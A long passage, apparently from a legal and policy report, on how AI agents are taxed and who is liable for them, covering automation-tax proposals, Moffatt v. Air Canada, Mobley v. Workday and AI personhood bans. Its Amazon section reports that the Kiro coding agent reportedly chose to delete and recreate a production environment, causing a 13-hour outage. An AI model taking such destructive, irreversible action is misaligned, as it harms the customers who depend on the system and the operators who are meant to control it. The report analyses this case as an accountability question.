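Calling the agent an employee changes none of these figures. The tax is due on wages, and BNY pays its digital employees none.

The payroll tax may give firms less reason to choose agents than the $7,650 suggests. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that workers bear most of the employer's share through lower pay. If the clerk would have earned $107,650 without the tax, the clerk costs the company the same either way, and the tax gives it no reason to prefer the agent. But Michel also accepts that payroll tax changes behaviour. If lower take-home pay leads some people to work less, employers have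 to offer more to fill their jobs, and so bear part of the tax themselves. The $7,650 is best read as the most the tax could add to the cost of this clerk, and its effect on the company's choice is probably smaller.

### When a firm can deduct the cost

Tax law can also favour machines through the timing of deductions. A firm normally deducts wages in the year it pays them, but traditionally had to spread the deduction for long-lasting equipment and software over several years. In 2017 Congress let firms deduct the whole cost of such assets at once, began withdrawing that treatment after 2023, and restored it permanently in 2025, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026).

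*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), a brief for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, compares a $500,000 machine with an employee who earns $500,000 over ten years. At a 21% tax rate, the machine's buyer saves $105,000 in tax in the first year, while the employer saves $10,500 a year for ten years. The totals are equal, but the machine's tax saving is worth more because it comes sooner.

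Michel replies that immediate deduction treats capital the same as wages, since in both cases the firm deducts what it spends when it spends it. He is right about a firm that pays cash, because it spends the full $500,000 in the first year, while the employer still has most of its money. A firm that borrows does better, because it can take the entire deduction before it has repaid much of the loan, and it can usually deduct the interest as well. Wamhoff and colleagues note that even many supporters of immediate deduction worry that this combination could become a tax shelter.

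A company that rents an agent by the month gains little from this. A subscription is normally an operating cost, so the company deducts it as it pays, much as it does with wages. The timing advantage goes to whoever owns the servers, perhaps the vendor or a data centre company. The renting company benefits only if competition forces the owner to pass on the saving, so the law may be subsidising AI agents without affecting that company's own tax return.

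### Estimates of the tax on labour and capital

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure the overall difference, estimated that labour faced an effective tax rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate for software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 reforms. More generous depreciation rules, which let firms deduct the cost of assets sooner, explained about half of that fall. These estimates predate the sale of AI agents and cover everything from spreadsheets to industrial robots.

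They argue that this matters because of tasks that machines do only slightly more cheaply than people. A task might cost a firm $100 with a worker, including $20 in tax, and $95 with a machine, including $3 in tax. The firm would automate to save $5. Without the taxes, the worker would cost $80 and the machine $92, so the firm would be choosing the method that uses more resources. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation with little gain in productivity "so-so automation".

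In their model, the best policy would tax labour at about 18% and capital at about 27%, and moving to those rates would raise employment by 4.02%. If Congress left existing taxes alone, the model supports an automation tax of 10.15%, so firms would automate a task only when doing so cut its cost by more than that. Employment would then rise by 1.14%. These results are less certain than their decimal places suggest, because they depend on assumptions about how much people would work and save at different tax rates.

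Michel thinks the 5% figure comes mostly from failing to account properly for the timing of deductions. He cites a Treasury estimate that federal taxes take 17% of labour income on average, and another economist's finding that average effective rates on investment generally fall between the mid-20s and mid-30s. On those numbers, the tax system does not favour machines. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, adds that the 2025 law taxes short-lived assets about the same as wages but still taxes most long-lived ones more heavily. Part of the disagreement is about what belongs in a tax rate. Both the 25.5% and 33.5% rates for labour include items most people would not call taxes. The first includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, and the second also counts cash transfers and unemployment insurance as an implicit tax on working.

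There is also evidence that cheaper equipment doesn't always reduce employment. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study comparing American counties with high and low exposure to faster tax write-offs. In the highly exposed counties, employment rose by 2% more and investment by 3.3% more, while wages didn't change. Firms that bought machines apparently needed people to work with them. This result is a reason not to assume that every tax break for capital leads firms to replace workers, although AI agents could turn out differently because vendors sell many of them to do a person's whole job.

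### Proposals to tax automation

The difference also matters to governments because it affects their revenue. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) puts taxes on labour at two-thirds of federal revenue, and *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts them at about three-quarters. If the agent replaces the $100,000 clerk and the clerk finds no other job, the government loses the clerk's income tax and $15,300 in payroll tax, counting the employee's half. The vendor pays corporate tax only on its profit. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Their employees do pay tax.

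Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of data that models process, because he thinks the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". In August 2026 three House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). These rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or lower and increase as it rises above that. The money would fund jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

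If one of these companies sold the agent in the example and passed on the whole tax, the customer would pay about $3,000 more. The payroll tax on the clerk is $7,650, so the bill's starting rates would only narrow the gap.

Proposals that directly target the replacement of workers face a problem of definition. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asked in the Bloomberg Government article, "What counts as one robot?" A BNY digital employee contains several agents, so it could count as one robot or many. If Congress taxed each "AI employee", the bank could merge its nearly 140 into one or remove them from the staff directory without changing what the software does. A tax based on the label would therefore mostly lead companies to relabel their software.

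Counting lost jobs is hardly easier. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that a law firm might hire fewer junior lawyers without dismissing anyone, and that a new company could use machines from the start and have no workers to replace. A tax on layoffs would miss both cases. Counting tokens avoids the question of who lost a job, but different models break the same text into different numbers of tokens, and the companies decide how. The House bill avoids some of this problem by taxing the tokens' value or, alternatively, revenue. The revenue option would also cover a vendor that charged per invoice.

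The bill still has one clause that depends on why a firm uses AI. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a firm running the model would owe the tax if it did so to reduce workforce costs, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). That firm would have an obvious reason to describe its agent as a tool that helps existing staff. Tax inspectors would need to compare the firm's payroll before and after it adopted the model.

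Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when consumers buy them and exempt AI that businesses use in production. Taxing business use makes each later product more expensive, and the tax can build up as goods pass from one firm to the next. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Their approach could replace lost revenue, but it would not change the company's choice between hiring a clerk and using an agent, because the agent would be exempt. Supporters of an automation tax want to change that choice, so they are partly trying to solve a different problem.

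It is also unclear whether changing the choice would help. If AI mostly makes workers more productive, a tax on it reduces wages as well as automation. A paper by Choi and Connell, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026), finds that any fixed tax or subsidy does serious harm if its designers have guessed wrong about how AI affects workers. Choi and Connell would instead tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when real wages rise. This is attractive given how little anyone knows, but wages also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as recessions and oil shocks, and the government could end up taxing AI for a fall it didn't cause.

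Congress may not adopt any of these proposals soon. An adviser quoted by Leddy in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* says Republicans have been largely quiet about a new AI tax. But a finance department can calculate how much each proposal would change the price of an agent, and economists can use past tax changes to estimate how firms would respond. No equivalent figure exists for the effect of selling the agent as a "teammate". A vendor could produce one by selling the same agent at the same price to two similar groups of customers, describing it as a digital worker to one group and as software to the other, and comparing how many clerks each group employed a year later.

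## Blaming the chatbot and blaming the user: Air Canada and Amazon

Companies also have to describe their AI systems after something goes wrong. When a passenger complained about bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline argued that it was not liable for that advice. When reporters linked an outage at Amazon to its coding agent, Kiro, Amazon said the user was to blame, not the AI.

### A chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

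On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Its chatbot said that people who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid about C$1,600 for the round trip and applied for a partial refund within a week. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

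The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

According to the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a phrase now widely remembered as the airline's argument. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill discussed below, quotes a BBC article that presents the phrase as Air Canada's own.

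The airline's argument, as Rivers recorded it, is strange because companies are usually liable for what their employees and legal agents tell customers. If the airline had persuaded Rivers that the chatbot was like an employee, it would probably have lost the case. To escape liability by how it described the chatbot, the airline had to present it as a person acting on its own behalf, and Rivers noted that the airline never explained why the law should treat the chatbot that way.

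Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. He said that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The result would probably have been the same if someone had given the advice by telephone.

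A different description of the chatbot, such as a clear warning that it could be wrong about fares, might have helped the airline. Rivers thought it reasonable to trust the chatbot because a customer had no way of knowing that one part of the site was less accurate than another. A warning would have weakened that reasoning.

The ruling binds no other court. In a message to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it relied on or any information about how the chatbot worked. A better-prepared defendant might do better, but it would still have to explain why it is not responsible for its own website.

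### Amazon and "user error"

In December 2025 an outage hit Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage had lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding agent, make some changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

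Amazon quickly published a rebuttal, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and saying that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. The newspaper had also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that this one happened elsewhere in Amazon.

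Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. The newspaper reported that AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever was operating them and given them the same permissions, much like letting Heath Ledger, the invoice agent, use its manager's login. It also reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which are the ones customers depend on.

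Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with or without AI. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, made a similar point to TechTarget: "AI or not, that likely shouldn't have that much access without peer review." But "user error" describes only part of what went wrong. An engineer let Kiro proceed, but someone also gave that engineer's role too much access, and AWS allowed the change without a second approval. Amazon has not said publicly who set up the role. Its remedy suggests that the missing approval was a problem with the company's rules as well as with one engineer's judgement.

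The comparison with "any developer tool" also overlooks that an ordinary script deletes what its author wrote it to delete, whereas Kiro itself reportedly chose to delete the environment. The engineer may have carelessly given Kiro that choice without ever deciding to delete the environment.

When a company calls its software a tool, who takes the blame depends on who counts as the user. In the dispute with a passenger, Air Canada was the chatbot's user, so treating the chatbot as part of the website made the airline pay. Inside Amazon, the user was an engineer. If another company ran Kiro with the same permissions, the user would be Amazon's customer. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which the product is not at fault.

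Amazon used the same explanation in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site. It said that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Yet it described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and again referred to user error. This is hard to accept, because if a colleague had given the engineer the same advice, an account of the outage would surely have counted it among the causes. Internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but according to Fortune, CNBC reported that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting about the outages.

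Calling software a tool does not ensure that users check its output. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's saved code). SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells software for checking code. Even so, the gap suggests that a peer-review rule may do more than telling engineers the code is their responsibility.

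### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the comparison for accidents in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and the operators relied on another reading that was wrong. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks after learning about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Newspapers blamed human error in their early headlines, meaning error by the operators rather than by the people who had designed or managed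 the plant.

Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall that they should have been able to correct. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that if the autopilot has met this standard, the pilot is the only part of the system left that could have failed.

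An approval prompt can have the same effect. If Kiro is considered to be working correctly whenever it asks for authorisation or a user has switched that request off, almost any destructive action becomes the user's mistake. The prompt is useful only if the person who sees it has enough time and information to refuse.

The Kiro outage only partly fits Elish's idea. The engineer seems to have had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since users can configure which actions Kiro may take. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". The engineer may therefore deserve some of the blame, but probably did not control the company's approval policy.

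Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press reported a computer error. By then, months of investigation had traced the fault to the software, and technicians could detect the malfunction only through patients' reports of pain. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have worked out what happened. Few companies will want to publish who set the permissions and which approvals were missing, but doing so can reduce the risk.

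Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but she suggests that one can affect the other. People who blame themselves for an accident, unlike the managers who shifted some accountability to ALEX-3, may never use their legal rights.

### California's ban on one defence

California has legislated against the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, these defendants cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

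The Senate committee's analysis used the Air Canada case as its example of an attempted defence, but acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with one. The law is therefore mostly preventive. Its supporters did not want to wait decades while companies tested the argument in court.

TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text addresses much of this concern, because defendants may still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

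AB 316 removes an excuse without creating a new ground for suing. A passenger in Moffatt's position would still have to prove that the airline had been careless. The law also still allows a company to blame the user, as Amazon did. Suppose a hospital's AI agent deletes part of a medical record, and a patient harmed as a result sues the agent's vendor. The vendor can't argue that the agent did it by itself, but it can argue that the hospital gave the agent permission to delete records. That might well be true and relevant, and a court would then need to ask who had chosen the default permissions and whether the vendor had warned about them.

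The California rule has the advantage of covering any system that meets a broad definition of AI, whether a company calls it a chatbot, a tool or a digital employee.

### Making AI a legal person, or forbidding it

In February 2017 the European Parliament took nearly the opposite approach. In a resolution on robotics, it asked the European Commission to consider several ways of handling damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution did not bind the Commission.

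The case for electronic personhood was understandable, because a victim might have nobody to sue if a robot's behaviour became hard to trace to anyone's carelessness. But if Air Canada's chatbot had been an electronic person, it would have owed Moffatt $650.88 and could not have paid unless the law made the airline fund or insure it. The law could require the airline to carry that insurance without making the chatbot a person.

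In 2017 the computer scientist Bryson and the legal scholars Diamantis and Grant objected, as Desai and Riedl later did, that people could hide behind such robots to avoid liability. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission arguing that the proposal overestimated what robots could do. They also objected to modeling the robots' legal status on that of companies, the usual model for non-human legal persons, because companies have people who direct them. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in a 2020 resolution on liability the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

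Some American scholars still see a use for AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that advanced AI systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts so that courts can hold them accountable. An agent with goals and assets might obey the law to avoid losing those assets. This is possible in principle, but nobody has shown that fines would reliably change an AI agent's behaviour.

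Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare that it is not conscious, or both. By September 2026, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted bans on AI personhood. Idaho's, the earliest, was mainly a response to campaigns for the legal rights of animals and nature, and mentioned AI almost in passing.

Elsewhere the bills have made less progress. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but the state was not among the four with a ban in September. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law. In November, Trau reported that Ohio lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for passing any AI regulation (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

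Some sponsors of the bills against AI personhood have religious reasons, while others worry about liability. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" if it is not a person. But no American court treats AI as a person now, so a ban does little to change who pays. Its main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills, argues that existing law can hold several parties responsible and that a ban "does not sharpen corporate accountability".

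The bans may also be easier to get around than they look. AI Frontiers notes that the state laws do not address whether something that is not a legal person can run a corporation. If it can, someone could set up a company with very little money and have AI agents make its decisions. A customer could sue the company but might be unable to collect anything.

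## Mobley v. Workday: when a software company is an employer's agent

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, sued the hiring software company Workday for discrimination in a federal court in California. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. He is trying to hold the software supplier responsible and did not sue any of the employers. In the Air Canada case, the company that used the chatbot on its website had to pay for the chatbot's bad advice.

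Workday's position has changed little since its first response, in which it called itself a software provider that helps customers screen applicants, according to the summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In November 2026 it told the court that it was "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has found Workday liable or found that its software discriminated against anyone.

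### Why the category matters

Mobley relies mainly on three federal laws: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act. They apply to employers and employment agencies, and each counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. None of them covers a company merely because it makes hiring software. If Workday is only a toolmaker, Mobley has no claim against it under these laws, even if its software puts older applicants at a serious disadvantage.

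Agency law usually makes a principal answer for its legal agent. Mobley argues that under these statutes the legal agent is liable as well.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he had not alleged whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. His amended complaint argued that Workday was an employment agency, a legal agent of the employers, or an "indirect employer" with power over their hiring.

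### Judge Lin's ruling of July 2024

Lin answered in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they plausibly support a claim.

Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. An employment agency "procures" workers, which she took to mean finding candidates for employers. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only after deciding to apply, so the software was screening an existing applicant rather than finding one for the employer.

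Lin allowed the legal-agent theory to proceed. Several appeals courts had held that an outside company can be liable as an employer if an employer delegates to it something employers traditionally do themselves. In one case, a company that administered retirement benefits was held liable for using life-expectancy tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin applied the same test to hiring. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers let its software reject some candidates and advance others, and that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote.

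Workday's own marketing partly supported this. On its website, the company offered to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process" ("dispositioning" is recruiters' jargon for deciding what happens to an application). Mobley also said he had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. The marketing language had a legal effect here only as evidence of what the software did.

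Lin saw no reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to people. Otherwise, she pointed out, the benefits administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

The legal agent in this theory is Workday, the company, which can sign contracts, appear in court and pay damages. Lin's wording is sometimes unclear about this, as when she compares "an automated agent" with a live human one, but she concluded that Workday itself was plausibly the employers' legal agent. Her ruling is therefore compatible with DeMott's view that a program cannot be a legal agent.

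Lin also worried about a gap in the law. She imagined a vendor that knew its tool screened out everyone who had attended a historically black college, and sold it to employers without telling them. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

This is a good argument for the theory in general, but it helps Mobley's own case less. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. That left his claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing how its software works. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws,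 took this view of vendors' tools in guidance described by Law and the Workplace, but withdrew its AI hiring guidance in January 2025.

Mobley could in principle have sued the employers, but proving a pattern against each one would have been hard, because a single rejection is weak evidence of why a company turned someone down. Lin compared his record to that of a hundred qualified applicants who were all rejected by one employer, because Workday was the common factor in every rejection.

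### The spreadsheet comparison

To show the theory's limits, Lin described an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40. This is blatant age discrimination, but the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's legal agent, because the employer chose the column and the cut-off, and the software has no part in deciding whom to hire. Similarly, an email provider does not become an employer's legal agent when the employer uses its service to send rejections.

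Whether a vendor is a legal agent therefore depends on whether the employer has handed over some of the judgement about which applicants should go forward. Automation alone isn't enough, since even a spreadsheet can filter out a thousand people in a second.

If a hospital advertises a nursing job and tells its software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the software is working much like a spreadsheet, even if the rejections go out at 2 a.m. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a law firm's account of the ruling, points out that Mobley's quick rejections might have come from simple "knockout" rules such as this. Their speed suggests that a program acted, but it doesn't show whose rule the program applied.

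If the hospital instead uses the software to score how well each applicant fits the job, the vendor's model helps determine what counts as a good fit. A recruiter might then read only the 50 applications with the highest scores. The software has not formally rejected the other 950 people, but their lower scores mean nobody will read their applications. That looks like delegation, even if the recruiter later sends every rejection herself.

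The features now in dispute are closer to scoring applicants than to checking whether they hold a licence. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that its customers choose whether to switch these features on and how to configure them, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject.

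### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which people have to opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard a "low bar". The applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers, but Lin found that they shared the alleged injury of having to compete on unequal terms because of Workday's recommendations. Workday replied that the ruling relied on "allegations, not evidence" (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026).

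Workday told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure counts applications rather than people, and AI didn't necessarily reject them. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. In July 2025 Lin extended it to people screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform, but Lin was more interested in whether it scored or ranked applicants.

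Three more named plaintiffs have since joined Mobley, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March 2026 Lin found that the California claims lacked a sufficient link to the state but let the plaintiffs amend them. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order did little and the case continues.

On 27 May 2026 Lin suggested that California law did apply, and on 22 June she ruled that the state claims could proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs had by then alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which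 a company acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in hiring. This helps the plaintiffs, since an earlier California claim that Workday had aided discrimination by its customers failed partly because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated.

In the same June ruling, Lin allowed a disability claim based on indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. She threw out two other additions because she had not given the plaintiffs permission to make them. One was a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff, and the other was a theory that Workday was liable because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

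Other decisions favored Workday or left questions open. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 1 June that Workday would not have to hand over bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that they can't. If the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, agreed with them, the federal age claim would fail even if Workday was a legal agent.

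The plaintiffs now also want to bring nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because age data was lacking, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday's account is accurate, these would be serious weaknesses at trial.

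Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs get one of those outcomes. To detect disparate impact, one would need to know whether the features widened the difference in success rates between groups such as older and younger applicants. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

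### Chang's defence of the legal-agent theory

*Algorithm as Agent*, Chang's September 2026 essay published by the Stanford Law Review, defends Lin's approach against a change in American law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The EEOC had supported Mobley's theory in a brief in his case, and the Trump administration has since turned against disparate-impact claims. The theory might therefore seem to have lost its basis.

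Chang replies that the case for treating Workday as an agent never depended on the EEOC. Congress used the word "agent" in Title VII without defining it, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that an undefined common-law term in a statute normally keeps its common-law meaning. Chang takes that meaning from the Restatement, which tests for assent and control. He argues that assent is easy to show because employers sign a contract with Workday and upload their vacancies.

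Control is the difficult part, since an employer can't inspect Workday's model or supervise each score. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch features off, reconfigure them, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the employer keeps the right to control but hands over the screening.

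The argument about the word "agent" is persuasive. The argument about control is weaker, because a customer can usually cancel a contract with any supplier, including the maker of a spreadsheet. The power to reconfigure or overrule the software is better evidence, but the more an employer uses that power, the less it has delegated. The control argument is also in some tension with Lin's ruling. To distinguish an earlier case that protected individual supervisors from liability, she noted that Workday's tools were not alleged to be under its customers' tight control. Control and delegation are compatible, since an employer can instruct an outside recruiter and still let the recruiter choose the candidates, but the plaintiffs will need evidence of both.

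Workday has the opposite difficulty, because stressing that customers configure the features and make the decisions weakens the claim of delegation but provides some of the evidence of control.

In Chang's view, whether a vendor is an employer's agent depends on how much weight its software has in the decision. A vendor that supplies a candidate database with no scoring is not an agent, but one whose software rejects people before anyone reads their applications is. If the software only makes recommendations, the answer depends on how recruiters use them. The vendor is a legal agent if recruiters almost never overrule its recommendations, even if they formally have the power to do so.

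Under this test, whether Workday counts as an employer's agent depends on how the employer oversees the software, whereas in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues the category seemed to affect oversight. If two employers bought identical software, Workday might be the legal agent of the one whose recruiters approve everything but not of the one whose recruiters check carefully. The test makes sense in a single case because it depends on who really made the decision. It is awkward for a class action, though, and supports Workday's argument that a court could judge agency only job by job. It also makes a vendor's liability depend on how well its customers' staff do their work.

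Chang treats some disputed facts as settled. He writes that fast rejection emails "confirm" that Workday's software acts autonomously, although simple knockout rules could also explain them. He also presents the agreement among Lin, California's regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers as independent evidence, even though the lawyers represent a client and the regulators finished their rules after Lin's order.

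Chang expects vendors to object that the theory would cripple the software industry. He answers that staffing agencies have faced similar liability for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the risk by contract. This is reasonable, but a contract could also make the employer repay everything the vendor loses. Calling the vendor a legal agent would then let applicants sue it, but the employer would still pay.

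### What has changed outside the courtroom

Law firms have responded with plenty of advice for employers. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) told them to audit their vendors and ask for contractual assurances. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, suggests listing every use of AI in hiring, considering regular tests for adverse impact, keeping human review meaningful, and checking contracts for indemnities and audit rights. This advice doesn't show how many employers have taken these steps. Indemnities aren't evidence of a change in practice either, since Chang describes them as something Workday already negotiates with its customers.

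The law itself offers firmer evidence of change. California's employment regulations of October 2025 define an "agent" as anyone who, on an employer's behalf, carries out a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated decision system. The wording is close to Lin's, but that doesn't prove her ruling caused it. Federal enforcement offers less evidence. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, even before a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

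In January 2026 applicants sued Eightfold, which recommends candidates to recruiters, under credit-reporting laws instead of claiming that it was the employers' legal agent. Chang links this choice to Eightfold's smaller role in hiring decisions. If the applicants win, vendors could be liable for compiling reports on people even when recruiters make every hiring decision.

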